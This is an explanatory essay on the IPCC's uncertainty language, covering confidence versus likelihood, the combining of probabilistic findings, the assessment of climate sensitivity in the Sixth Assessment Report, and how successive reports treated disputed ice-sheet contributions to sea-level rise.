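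The 2005 guidance had three scales. The first described the amount of evidence and the level of agreement in words. The second gave likelihoods, with almost the same percentages as today. The third expressed confidence as the chance of being correct, with levels of "very high" (at least 9 in 10), "high" (about 8 in 10), "medium" (about 5 in 10), "low" (about 2 in 10) and "very low" (less than 1 in 10).

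In principle, likelihood applied to whether a well-defined outcome would occur, and confidence to whether a model, an analysis or a statement was correct. The two overlapped when a statement predicted an outcome, as in "the glacier will shrink". An author who thought this had an 80% chance of happening could correctly call it "likely" or express "high confidence" in it, and a reader would reasonably have wondered what the difference was.

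The Working Group co-chairs explained the change in the IPCC's *Annex A*, which compares the two approaches, and in a reply to the InterAcademy Council published alongside it. They kept the five confidence terms but removed the odds, leaving numbers only for likelihood, so that nobody could interpret a confidence level as a subjective probability. The Council had objected to assigning such probabilities to ill-defined outcomes.

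This made the distinction clearer, but nobody can now check the calibration of the confidence terms by counting how many findings were correct. If authors publish a hundred findings with an 8 in 10 chance of being correct and only fifty turn out to be, the count shows that they were overconfident. The same result for a hundred findings made with "high confidence" in the present sense would look bad, but it would not contradict anything the authors had claimed. The IPCC still calls the whole vocabulary "calibrated", including the confidence terms.

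Mastrandrea and colleagues made other changes that attracted less notice:

- The 2005 guidance presented criteria A to F as a hierarchy that authors should go down as far as they felt appropriate. The later note dropped the hierarchy.
- The older grid named only its four corners. Authors could add a middle category, but the IPCC warned them not to overuse it as a "safe" option. "Medium" is now a standard rating for both evidence and agreement, and the warning has gone.
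- In 2005 the IPCC wanted key findings to be quantitative and to give explicit time frames as far as possible. Authors now only have to avoid findings so general that they lose substantive meaning.

The last change is hard to understand, given that the InterAcademy Council had just criticised Working Group II for conclusions without dates. Mastrandrea and colleagues also responded cautiously on expert elicitation. They ask authors only to "consider" formal methods when appropriate, which is weaker than the Council's recommendation.

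### Two "likely" findings may not be likely together

A likelihood term, however well documented, applies only to its own finding. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments: Confidence, Probability and Decision*, imagine one group of IPCC authors reporting that low rainfall is likely and another reporting that low temperatures are likely. A farmer whose crop fails only if both happen cannot tell from these two findings whether the combination is likely.

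The lowest probability that counts as "likely" is 66%. If a finding about rainfall and a finding about temperature each have that probability and are independent, the chance that both are true is 0.66 × 0.66, or about 44%, which the IPCC would call "about as likely as not".

The probability of both could be lower still. If 66 of 100 equally probable futures have low rainfall and 66 have low temperatures, at least 32 must have both, because 66 and 66 add up to 132. If the two tend to exclude each other, as few as 32 futures may have both, and the combination would be "unlikely". If they always occur together, 66 will have both. Each finding might also be close to certain, so a reader who knows only that each is likely knows only that the probability of both is at least 32%.

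The problem grows quickly with more findings. If each finding has a 66% probability and they are all independent, the chance that all are true is about 29% for three findings and about 1.6% for ten. Findings in a climate report are seldom independent, because they usually have causes in common. This may raise the joint probability or lower it, and for three findings at 66% it can be zero. Anyone who combines a summary's "likely" statements into a single story about the future needs to know how the statements are related, and people who wrote separate chapters may never have discussed it.

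Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to evaluate two findings separately when one depends on the other. For example, authors might say that a river's flow will likely fall by 5 to 30%, and that if it does, a species of fish will very likely decline. Using the lowest probabilities that fit these terms, the chance that both happen is 0.66 × 0.9, or about 59%, which is less than "likely". The advice is good as long as the condition stays with the finding, but a journalist might drop it and report only that the fish will very likely decline.

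### How confidence and likelihood combine

The river team attached medium confidence to a likelihood, and it is unclear whether the rules allowed this. Under criteria E and F, confidence in a probability "should be" high or very high. But Mastrandrea and colleagues write that authors need not mention the confidence level if it is high or very high, which suggests that authors may give a probability with lower confidence if they state the level. The co-chairs were stricter in their reply to the InterAcademy Council, writing that authors should assign a probability "only" when confidence is high or very high. On that reading, the team should have dropped "likely" and given the range with medium confidence alone.

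The Fifth Assessment Report took the looser view. It says, for example, that 1983–2012 was *likely* the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, with *medium confidence*. The medium confidence could apply to the evidence about temperatures over those 1,400 years or to the claim that the probability is at least 66%.

Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018), in *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*, showed that this matters by working out what follows from other findings in the same assessment. These concerned equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. The IPCC judged it likely to lie between 1.5 and 4.5°C, with high confidence, and very unlikely to exceed 6°C, with medium confidence.

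If there is at least a 66% probability that the value lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, the probability that it exceeds 6°C is at most about a third, which makes it "unlikely". This follows by arithmetic from a finding with high confidence, so presumably it deserves high confidence too. Yet the report's own statement about values above 6°C has only medium confidence. If confidence belongs to a range of outcomes, the report appears to assign two different levels to values above 6°C. That is hard to explain by saying that scientists knew more about the middle of the range than about its upper end.

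Helgeson and colleagues resolve this by attaching confidence to the probability claim instead of the outcome. IPCC authors could then have medium confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C is under 10%, and high confidence that it is under a third. These are different claims, so they don't conflict, and the second is easier to support. On this view, authors can raise their confidence by widening the probability range, without doing more research.

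Their model gives the idea a mathematical form. A *probability distribution* for climate sensitivity is a curve that assigns a probability to every range of values. The model links each confidence level to a set of these curves, and each higher level includes all the curves from the levels below it, plus others. An outcome's probability at a given confidence level is the range from the lowest to the highest probability that any curve in that level's set gives it.

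In an example from Bradley and colleagues, the medium-confidence set has two probability curves. One puts the probability of values above 6°C at almost zero and the other at just under 10%, so at medium confidence such values are "very unlikely". The high-confidence set adds three curves, and the one with the fattest upper tail puts the probability at 20%. At high confidence, the finding is therefore only that the probability lies between 0 and 20%. Adding curves can never narrow the range, so raising the confidence level can never make the finding more precise.

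The model conflicts with the order in which authors usually work. They assess evidence and agreement, then confidence, and only then consider a probability. Helgeson and colleagues point out that this fixes the confidence level before anyone has chosen a probability range, so authors cannot trade one for the other. In 2017, Katharine Mach, who helped write the 2010 note, and others proposed making likelihood alone the preferred way to report a finding. Helgeson and colleagues disagree. The same probability can rest on a little evidence or a great deal, and a government choosing between two policies might reasonably prefer the one supported by more evidence.

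This last point led them to Brian Hill's earlier theory of decisions, which holds that a decision-maker should require more confidence when more is at stake. Someone deciding whether to board a bus without a ticket can use a narrow probability range held with low confidence. A government siting a nuclear plant should use the wider range held with high confidence, and guard against the worse probabilities it contains. Bradley and colleagues therefore recommend that the IPCC sometimes report the same outcome at two confidence levels, which they had never seen it do. They also note that the guidance notes contain no advice on how to balance the width of a probability range against confidence. By picking one combination, IPCC authors may appear to be telling readers how cautious to be, which is not a scientific question.

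*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a philosophical critique of the model, focuses on what the curves represent. They might be rival hypotheses about an objective chance, like different estimates of how often a bent coin lands heads. Confidence would then be the authors' degree of belief that the true chance lies somewhere in the set. The critic accepts that this is coherent but argues that it does not fit climate science. Climate sensitivity has a definite value, and the curves in the literature differ because of incomplete knowledge and different assumptions, not because climate sensitivity itself varies by chance.

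Alternatively, each curve might represent what someone could reasonably believe about climate sensitivity given all the evidence. The critic considers this more plausible, but sees two obstacles. First, for most quantities nobody has produced even one such curve, let alone a set. Scientists have studied climate sensitivity far more than most quantities, yet a 2020 study led by Steven Sherwood was among the first to produce such a curve for it. Second, if all the curves are compatible with the evidence, there is no accepted way to rank them by plausibility.

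The critic also objects to how Helgeson and colleagues describe confidence, which they compare to what the economist John Maynard Keynes called the weight of evidence, roughly the amount of evidence behind a probability. If every curve already takes all the evidence into account, the critic argues, then every set of curves rests on the same evidence. All the sets should therefore carry the same confidence, and nesting them would serve no purpose. Authors could instead use the curves published in individual studies, each based on part of the evidence. But the critic argues that no single curve would then represent anyone's overall belief, and ranges that combine the curves would be arbitrary.

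This objection largely succeeds against using the model to write reports. An author team does not have a set of complete probability distributions to sort, and Bradley and colleagues concede that the IPCC would need a common scale to ensure that "high confidence" meant the same thing to different teams. Nobody has built such a scale. The claim that no principled ranking exists is weaker, because it rests mainly on the critic not having found one in the literature, which does not show that one is impossible.

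The argument about the weight of evidence is weaker than it seems, because Helgeson and colleagues apply confidence to claims, and the same body of evidence can support some claims more than others. In the river example, Costa's measurements support the claim that the flow will fall by less than 30% much better than the claim that it will fall by more than 5%. All three studies may support a vague claim when only one supports a precise one. It seems reasonable to say that the vague claim then has more evidence behind it, even though the body of evidence hasn't changed.

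The objection still allows a more modest use of the model, which is to check whether a chapter's published findings contradict each other. The findings are consistent if some nested sets of curves would satisfy all of them, whether or not the authors started from those sets. Such sets exist for the climate sensitivity findings, so the apparent contradiction disappears. This does not show that the authors had the model in mind, and consistent findings can still be wrong. But a reviewer could apply the test without knowing anything about the authors' discussions.

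Helgeson and colleagues are right that authors can report higher confidence by claiming less. The InterAcademy Council had already seen this happen when it complained about findings too vague to be false. From the same three studies, the river team could have reported "more likely than not" with high confidence instead of "likely" with medium confidence. Both versions would comply with the 2010 note, and its definition of a traceable account does not require authors to disclose this choice.

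## Climate sensitivity: lines of evidence that came to agree

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, once the planet again loses as much heat as it absorbs. Reaching that balance would take thousands of years. By convention, it excludes the slow effects of changing ice sheets. Scientists infer climate sensitivity from several kinds of indirect evidence, and IPCC authors have to judge what the combined evidence supports.

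In 1979 a panel of the US National Research Council under Jule Charney proposed a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C but did not estimate how likely the true value was to lie within it. The table gives the IPCC's three most recent assessments.

| Report | Best estimate | Likely range | Other bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2007) | About 3°C | 2–4.5°C | Very unlikely below 1.5°C; values well above 4.5°C remain possible |
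| Fifth (2013) | None | 1.5–4.5°C (high confidence) | Extremely unlikely below 1°C (high confidence); very unlikely above 6°C (medium confidence) |
| Sixth (2021) | 3°C | 2.5–4°C (high confidence) | Very likely between 2°C (high confidence) and 5°C (medium confidence); virtually certain above 1.5°C |

In 2013, 34 years after Charney's report, the IPCC returned to his range for climate sensitivity, and eight years later it halved the width. It gave no best estimate in 2013 because the lines of evidence did not agree on a value. The main problem was that estimates from thermometer records were lower than other evidence suggested. A leading estimate, by Otto and colleagues, was 2.0°C, with a 90% range of 1.2 to 3.9°C. The IPCC lowered the bottom of its likely range to accommodate such results and did not formally combine the lines of evidence.

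Chapter 7 of the sixth Working Group I report, *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), explains how the disagreement was resolved. Its traceable account of climate sensitivity takes up about 17 large pages.

### Process understanding

Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.93 watts of heating to each square metre of the Earth. As the planet warms, it sends more heat back to space. Forster and colleagues estimate the extra loss at 1.16 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, after allowing for feedbacks such as changes in clouds. Warming stops when the extra loss equals the extra heating, so the sensitivity is one number divided by the other:

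3.93 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 3.4°C

The heat loss per degree has a standard deviation of 0.40 watts. The sensitivity is 2.5°C if the true figure is one standard deviation higher, at 1.56, and 5.2°C if it is one lower, at 0.76. Equal errors in the heat loss therefore produce a lopsided range of sensitivities, which is one reason scientists have found it harder to rule out high values than low ones. Forster and colleagues, who also allow for uncertainty in the heating, give a likely range of 2.5 to 5.1°C and a very likely range of 2.1 to 7.7°C.

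Forster and colleagues also had to decide whether errors in the two numbers are related. The two tend to vary together in climate models, and allowing for this would narrow the range by 14%. They treated the numbers as independent because nobody had established a robust physical reason for the link. This is close to the best a traceable account can be, since a reader can see the choice, the reason for it and its effect on the range.

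### The instrumental record

Between 1850–1900 and 2006–2019 the surface warmed by about 1.03°C. The net heating that caused this had risen by 2.20 watts per square metre, but the planet's energy imbalance, the heat it was still accumulating, had risen by 0.59. The warming so far had therefore offset only 1.61 watts. Scaling up to a doubling of carbon dioxide gives:

3.93 × 1.03 ÷ (2.20 − 0.59) ≈ 2.5°C

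The 90% range is 1.6 to 4.8°C. Three revisions raised this estimate above the 2.0°C of 2013. Better temperature records showed more warming, and scientists concluded that aerosols (fine particles in the air) had offset more of the greenhouse heating than they had thought. Because less net heating had caused more warming, the climate must be more sensitive. The estimated heating from doubled carbon dioxide also rose by 8%.

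Forster and colleagues then made a fourth change, which is harder to quantify, to account for what climate scientists call the *pattern effect*. The western tropical Pacific has warmed relatively fast so far, and warming there is especially effective at sending heat to space. The eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean have lagged, and warming there has the opposite effect. If they catch up, each further degree will send less extra heat to space, and the calculation above will have underestimated the sensitivity. Scientists can test the historical calculation in a climate model, because they know the model's actual sensitivity. It gave 1.8°C for a model with a sensitivity of 5.0°C, and 4.1°C for another with a sensitivity of 5.5°C.

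One method of estimating the correction raises the central value from 2.5 to 2.7°C, and another raises it to 3.5°C, with a 90% range of 1.7 to 13.8°C. Forster and colleagues did not choose between the methods. For this line of evidence, they gave lower limits but no best estimate or upper limit, and they calculated the lower limits as if there were no pattern effect.

The thermometer record came to agree with the other evidence partly because it now constrains climate sensitivity less. In 2013 it appeared to set both a lower and an upper bound, but it now sets only a lower one. The tighter upper bound had to come from other evidence.

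### Past climates

During the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, the world was 5 to 7°C colder than before industrialisation. Scientists can estimate what caused the cooling and use that to work out climate sensitivity. They can do the same for warm periods millions of years ago, although they have only indirect evidence of how much carbon dioxide the air contained at the time.

Forster and colleagues averaged the studies of the ice age and those of earlier warm periods separately, then took the mean of the two averages, which was 3.4°C. A reader can almost reproduce this from their table of studies. The two ice-age studies have central values of 3.8 and 2.6°C, which average 3.2°C. Five of the six warm-period studies also have central values, but the sixth gives only a range, 3.3 to 5.6°C. Using the midpoint of that range gives the published mean of 3.4°C, and leaving the study out gives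 3.3°C. Forster and colleagues don't say which they did, but the average upper limit they report for the warm periods, 4.9°C, can be reproduced only by including all six studies.

They left out a third group of studies, covering repeated cycles of ice ages and warmer intervals, which gave some of the highest estimates, in one case 10.2°C. Two of their reasons concern the quality of the evidence. The effect of the ice sheets is very uncertain, and changes in the Earth's orbit complicate the calculation. They also left these studies out because several of them imply changes in feedbacks that are hard to reconcile with other evidence. Conflict with other evidence is a reasonable ground for doubting a study, but excluding studies partly for that reason weakens a later claim that independent lines of evidence agree.

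### Emergent constraints

An *emergent constraint* uses differences between climate models to estimate sensitivity. Suppose that models with higher sensitivity also simulate more warming since the 1970s. Researchers can fit a line to the models' results, then use the observed warming to estimate sensitivity from that line. One study that did this got 2.6°C. But with enough variables to choose from, thousands of such relationships will pass a test of statistical significance by chance.

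Forster and colleagues used only studies based on global or near-global temperature or energy flows. They excluded studies based on particular clouds, which mostly gave higher values (3.5 to 4°C), because such studies assume that models simulate every other feedback without bias. The remaining studies had best estimates between 2.4 and 3.3°C.

Forster and colleagues list seven studies in their table. Six report 90% ranges, none of which extends above 4.2°C. For the seventh, the table gives only a 66% range, which ends at 4.5°C, so the top of its 90% range must be higher. Forster and colleagues then widened the result to a very likely range of 1.5 to 5°C, with medium confidence, because the studies reuse the same models and the method is still immature. They explain why they added uncertainty but not why the upper limit should be 5°C instead of, say, 5.5°C.

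### From four ranges to one

| Line of evidence | Central value | Likely | Very likely | Extremely likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process understanding | 3.4°C | 2.5–5.1°C | 2.1–7.7°C | |
| Instrumental record | 2.5–3.5°C | above 2.2°C | above 1.8°C | above 1.6°C |
| Past climates | 3.3–3.4°C | below 4.5°C | above 1.5°C | below 8°C |
| Emergent constraints | 2.4–3.3°C | | 1.5–5°C | |
| Combined | 3°C | 2.5–4°C | 2–5°C | |

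The combined range can be narrower than any of the ranges it came from. If two independent lines of evidence each make a value below 2°C improbable, together they make it even less probable. If only one of them can rule out a value, that value is still ruled out. Forster and colleagues state this principle and note that researchers can apply it formally with Bayesian statistics, but they apply it by judgment, rounding to the nearest half degree.

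They describe "broad support" for 2°C as the lower end of the very likely range, citing process understanding and the instrumental record. The support from the instrumental record is less clear. A very likely range leaves a 5% chance at each end, so the comparable figure from the instrumental record is its extremely likely lower limit, which is 1.6°C. Only process understanding supports 2°C by itself. The conclusion may still be right, because the lines of evidence strengthen each other and the instrumental limits ignore the pattern effect, but readers have to work that out for themselves.

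The upper limit of 5°C comes from emergent constraints, a line of evidence to which the IPCC authors had added uncertainty by hand. They recognized this weakness and offered as a check a statistical combination of the other three lines, which also puts the upper limit close to 5°C. For this they cite *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020).

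The likely range, which is the one most people quote, was derived more simply. Some lines of evidence had no likely range or only one end of it, so Forster and colleagues placed each limit "about halfway" between the best estimate and the corresponding very likely limit. With a best estimate of 3°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C, this gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The method is crude but not unreasonable. On a normal curve, the edge of the central 66% lies about 58% of the way from the middle to the edge of the central 90%. That would give 2.4 and 4.2°C, which round to the same figures at the nearest half degree.

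The best estimate of 3°C is the least documented step. Process understanding and past climates both give about 3.4°C, which would round to 3.5°C, and Forster and colleagues don't say how much weight they gave each line of evidence. They do describe the weighting for a related quantity, the *transient climate response*, which is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. For that estimate, they gave slightly more weight to the instrumental record and emergent constraints and reported the result to a tenth of a degree.

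The IPCC could not rule out values above 5°C, so it gave that upper limit medium confidence and the rest of the assessment high confidence. In a list of changes to a figure in Chapter 1, it replaced wording that had no confidence ratings with the summary's wording, which rates the two ends of the range separately. On a strict reading of the 2010 guidance, a probability with only medium confidence should not appear. The looser reading served readers better here, because it let the IPCC show which end to trust less. A cautious planner might still have preferred a higher limit with high confidence. The closest the assessment comes to this is the 8°C limit based on past climates.

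### Leaving out the models' own answers

Each climate model has its own climate sensitivity, and up to the third assessment these values were the IPCC's main evidence. Forster and colleagues did not count them as a line of evidence, mainly to avoid double counting. Models already help to estimate past heating, the pattern effect and many of the feedbacks, and emergent constraints depend entirely on models.

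Another reason was that modelling groups share code, so twenty models do not give twenty independent estimates. Developers may also retune or discard a model that performs badly, which may change its sensitivity, intentionally or not. The models' sensitivities have not converged after decades of development. They varied more in the newest generation than in the previous one, and some were above 5°C.

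The IPCC dropped the models' sensitivity values just as some of them became embarrassingly high, which a sceptic could find convenient. But the stated reasons would apply equally to models with low sensitivities, and Forster and colleagues cite researchers who took the same approach in 2006 and 2016, before the high values appeared. Forster and colleagues also compared the models with observations, rather than dismissing any for its sensitivity alone, and found that those above 5°C generally overestimated the warming since the 1970s.

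Still, the three kinds of evidence they set aside tended to give high estimates of climate sensitivity: studies of glacial cycles, cloud-based constraints and some of the newest models. They recorded a reason for each exclusion, so a reader who suspects that the range is too low can see which decisions to dispute.

### The same evidence by explicit calculation

Sherwood and 24 colleagues began their study after a 2015 workshop at Ringberg Castle in Germany. They used evidence from process understanding, the historical record and past climates, and left emergent constraints out of their main calculation. They combined the lines of evidence using Bayes's rule, whereas the IPCC authors used judgment.

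The method starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution describing what one would believe before seeing the evidence. Each line of evidence then supplies a *likelihood*, the probability of that evidence for each possible value of the sensitivity. (The IPCC uses "likelihood" differently.) Multiplying the prior by the likelihoods and rescaling the result gives an updated distribution. If one line showed that the sensitivity was above 3°C and another that it was between 0 and 4°C, the answer would be between 3 and 4°C. The two lines would be consistent, even though their separate ranges look very different.

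| | 66% range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sherwood and colleagues, main calculation | 2.6–3.9°C | 2.3–4.7°C |
| Sherwood and colleagues, widest limits under other assumptions | 2.3–4.5°C | 2.0–5.7°C |
| Forster and colleagues | 2.5–4°C | 2–5°C |

The comparison is approximate because Sherwood and colleagues estimated an "effective" sensitivity, based on the first 150 years after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. In long model runs, the equilibrium sensitivity for one doubling is about 6% higher on average, and the team put an uncertainty of 20% either way on that relationship.

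The two results are close, but they are not independent. Forster and three more of Chapter 7's twelve lead and coordinating lead authors also worked on the Sherwood study, so they had already assessed much of this evidence together. The chapter then used the study to check its own upper limit. The agreement shows that combining the lines of evidence by judgment gave much the same answer as combining them by formula. It is weaker evidence that a different group of experts would have reached that answer.

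Someone who disagrees with Sherwood and colleagues can change an assumption and see how the range changes, which nobody can do with "about halfway". Sherwood and colleagues made several such changes themselves. For example, they tried different priors, because their evidence is not strong enough to make the choice of prior irrelevant. Under the least favourable of their tests, the upper end of the 66% range is still 4.5°C, the same as Charney's, so the evidence against low values is more robust than the evidence against high ones.

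Sherwood and colleagues also looked for errors that could affect two lines of evidence at once, since multiplying the likelihoods assumes there are none. Many of the possible errors would cancel out. For instance, if scientists have misjudged the effect of airborne particles, the historical and ice-age estimates would probably be wrong in opposite directions. The pattern effect was more worrying, because a mistake about it could make both the historical and the process estimates too high. Using those two lines alone, the team found that allowing for the shared error widened the 90% range modestly, from 2.2–6.9°C to 2.1–7.4°C.

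The formula still relies on judgment. Experts chose the prior for each quantity and decided how wide each likelihood should be, which Sherwood and colleagues call partly "unavoidably subjective". The calculation fully documents the step from those inputs to the final range. Neither publication records how far individual authors differed before they settled on a number.

### Challenges in 2026

New measurements keep changing the inputs to the instrumental estimate. Meteorological Technology International's *Global warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 as heat accumulation hits record rate* summarises an annual update by more than 70 scientists, with Forster as lead author. The update found that the Earth's energy imbalance had doubled in recent decades and stood at a record high. In the historical formula, raising the imbalance from 0.59 to 0.79 watts, with everything else unchanged, would lift the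 estimated sensitivity from 2.5 to 2.9°C. But the warming and the heating have also increased, so the record imbalance alone does not show that the IPCC's range is too low.

Robson makes the opposite challenge in *#ECS in the real world*, a blog post hostile to the IPCC. He reports that Castle and colleagues at Oxford estimated the sensitivity at 2.6°C, using a statistical model of temperatures, ocean heat, greenhouse gases and other records from 1860 to 2023. He gives the IPCC's range as 2.6 to 3.9°C, but that is the 66% range from Sherwood and colleagues. The new estimate is inside the IPCC's likely range, near the bottom.

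Robson anticipates that reply. He argues that if the range were reasonable, new estimates would fall on both sides of its centre, but those based on historical data keep falling below it. This would be a serious objection if the estimates were independent, but they all draw on the same century and a half of warming. If the geographical pattern of that warming is temporary, most of them will be too low for the same reason. The chapter's own calculation gives 2.5°C before any correction for the pattern, almost the same as the new result.

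His argument therefore depends on whether the correction is justified, and the IPCC's case for it is incomplete. Forster and colleagues have high confidence that the true sensitivity is above the uncorrected figure, but they have no direct measurement of how far above, and their estimates of the correction rely on models. Sherwood and colleagues had already raised the possibility that the uneven warming of the Pacific is partly a lasting response to carbon dioxide that current models fail to reproduce. If so, the uncorrected figure would be closer to the truth.

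## Ice sheets and sea level: experts who did not agree

Estimates of climate sensitivity moved closer together between 2013 and 2021, but experts still disagree about sea level in 2100, mainly about how much Antarctica will contribute. Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, which leaves it vulnerable to a warming ocean. If the ice sheet disintegrated, sea level would rise by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. Specialists disagree about how soon disintegration could begin and how fast it would happen, and IPCC authors handled this disagreement differently in three successive reports.

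An ice sheet loses ice when its surface melts and when ice flows into the sea and breaks off as icebergs. Researchers can calculate surface melting reasonably well but have much more trouble with the flow. Most of the dispute is about whether the flow could suddenly speed up.

### The 2007 decision

In 2001 the IPCC judged the West Antarctic ice sheet stable until at least 2100. It also gave an upper bound for how fast the ice might disappear in later centuries, which it called highly uncertain. Then new observations showed parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than in model simulations. Some experts thought this was temporary noise, but many others reconsidered their views.

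Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, set out four options that the authors of the 2007 report had:

- They could use the existing ice-sheet models and explain their limitations.
- They could make estimates by several simpler methods and discuss how credible each one was. They considered this but decided against it, partly because the studies were new and not yet peer-reviewed.
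- They could leave out changes in ice flow and call the result a probable lower bound. They considered this too.
- They could leave out changes in ice flow and publish the result as a range with a caveat, which is what they did.

The projection combined the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of mountain glaciers, the surface melting of the ice sheets, and a small allowance for ice flow continuing at roughly its recent rate. This gave a sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century, across all the emissions scenarios. The summary's heading called this a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text warned that such changes could raise sea level further, and that there was "no consensus on their magnitude".

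The upper figure of 59 cm was low even without rapid ice loss. It was for 5.2°C of warming, although the IPCC's own projections went up to 6.4°C. It was also for about 2095, not 2100. RealClimate calculated that correcting for the warming adds 15 cm and correcting for the date adds 5 cm, for a total of 79 cm.

Working Group II treated the ice sheets differently in the same assessment, presenting a range of possible long-term contributions to sea level and stating its confidence in them. The relevant chapter called the loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets a "key vulnerability" because the effects would be large and irreversible.

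### What the authors told interviewers

*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) used interviews and IPCC documents to study how the 2007 IPCC authors reached their decision. The IPCC authors agreed that the new observations were the main reason, but O'Reilly and colleagues concluded that the organisation of the work had also made the uncertainty seem greater. The writing teams were new, the IPCC was more prominent than before, and the report divided sea level among several chapters instead of giving it a single chapter, as the 2001 report had.

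None of the people interviewed mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. Several authors, including Susan Solomon, a co-chair of Working Group I, said the decision was the best judgment possible with the information they had. O'Reilly and colleagues allow that the authors may have been right not to force an agreement. They also suggest that the report could have published the competing numbers and said openly that experts disagreed. The same report did something similar for climate sensitivity, showing widely differing estimates along with their probabilities.

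The authors were interviewed after the decision had been publicly criticised, so they had reason to defend it. The researchers were not neutral either. Oppenheimer had published one of the main criticisms in 2007 and was a lead author of the Working Group II chapter that the study contrasts favourably with Working Group I. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim that team organisation affected the result, because that claim is harder to check than the sequence of events.

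A careful reader of the 2007 summary could see what the authors had left out and why. Their choice among several ways of presenting the risk was much harder to see, and researchers had to ask them about it.

### A "likely" range and a low-confidence one

The table compares the projections under high emissions. The reports used somewhat different scenarios and starting dates, so the comparison is approximate.

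| Report | Rise by about 2100 | Treatment of the ice sheets | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (2007) | 0.26–0.59 m | Ice flow at roughly its recent rate | No likelihood term |
| Fifth (2013) | 0.52–0.98 m | Some faster flow, but no collapse of the parts of Antarctica grounded below sea level | Likely, medium confidence |
| Sixth (2021), main projection | 0.63–1.01 m | Processes understood with at least medium confidence | Likely, medium confidence |
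| Sixth (2021), additional projection | Up to 2.4 m at the 95th percentile | Also poorly understood processes, including collapsing ice cliffs | Low confidence |

In 2013 the authors began with a range that covered the middle 90% of the model results. Taken literally, this left a 5% chance that the sea would rise by more than 0.98 metres under high emissions. But they knew the models did not capture every source of uncertainty, so they kept the same range and called it "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%. The chance of a rise outside the range could then be as high as 34%, or 17% at each end if the two ends were equally probable.

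No calculation shows that 90% should become 66% rather than, say, 75%. The change was a judgment about how far to trust the models, and a sensible one, since treating a spread of model results as a complete account of uncertainty would have been worse. But the range did not show how high the sea might rise in the remaining cases, which is the most useful number for someone designing a sea wall. The IPCC cautioned that 0.98 metres was not an upper bound, because part of Antarctica might collapse.

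In 2021 the IPCC published two sets of sea level projections. The main set included only processes in which scientists had at least medium confidence. The other added processes in which they had low confidence, such as the early break-up of floating ice shelves and the collapse of ice cliffs. The Summary for Policymakers said that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions.

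The IPCC calls such a possibility a *low-likelihood, high-impact outcome*. The name is slightly misleading, because the definition also covers outcomes whose probability is "not well known", as was the case here. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert et al., 2024) connects this approach with methods for making decisions when experts cannot agree on a model or probabilities. A city can test its flood defences against a wide range of futures, instead of planning for a best estimate, and keep the option of strengthening them later. Most of the paper's authors had worked on IPCC reports, so they were partly describing their own practice.

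They also explain that a "low confidence" statement is the best available but rests on weak knowledge, and that new research could change it. Low confidence in a projection of 2 metres does not imply high confidence that the sea will rise by less, whereas calling an outcome "unlikely" does imply that its opposite is likely.

The two sets are much easier to understand than the 2007 caveat because readers can see in metres how much difference the disputed processes make. *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science* (Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison, 2025) gives 95th percentiles for 2100 of 1.6 metres in the medium-confidence set and 2.4 metres in the low-confidence set. By 2150, even the 83rd percentiles are 1.9 and 4.8 metres. But calling 2.4 metres a 95th percentile implies a known probability, and the IPCC did not assign a likelihood to the processes that separate the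 two sets, so the figure looks more exact than the knowledge behind it.

### Asking experts individually

Researchers had tried to put probabilities on the risk before 2007. For *Risk estimation of collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet* (2002), a panel of experts judged that the ice sheet would probably not collapse in the next few centuries. But they gave a 5% chance that within 200 years it would be raising sea level by at least 10 millimetres a year, which is nearly three times the present rate from all causes.

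Bamber and Aspinall (2013) used a more formal kind of expert elicitation, in which experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or can find out. For each question, the experts give a central estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. An expert who gives twenty such ranges should miss about two. If an expert misses ten, the organisers give little or no weight to that person's answers about ice sheets. Among experts who do well on the test, those with narrower ranges count for more.

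The median estimate was that ice sheets would add 29 cm to sea level by 2100, and the 95th percentile was 84 cm. Adding the other sources of sea-level rise made a total of more than a metre conceivable. Bamber and Aspinall called their median substantially larger than the contribution in the 2007 report. They also found that experts were undecided about whether the recent ice loss was a long-term trend or natural variation, which makes it hard to tell how far to project the loss forward.

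Bamber, Aspinall and three others repeated the exercise with 22 experts in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). At 2°C of warming, the median was 26 cm and the 95th percentile was 81 cm. At 5°C, the median was 51 cm and the 95th percentile was 178 cm.

According to Resources' *Iceman Cometh*, the second study paid particular attention to whether extreme ice losses would occur together. Suppose Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica each have a 5% chance of an extreme loss. The chance of all three happening is 1 in 8,000 if they are independent, and 1 in 20 if they always happen together. Whether the losses are linked therefore greatly affects the probability of the worst cases, and a group might never discuss it unless somebody asked.

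The IPCC made limited use of these studies. In 2013 it cited the wide spread of opinion in the first study as a sign that experts did not agree on the probability of a collapse. In 2021 it used the second study only in the low-confidence set, because nobody knew how many of the experts had allowed for processes such as collapsing ice cliffs.

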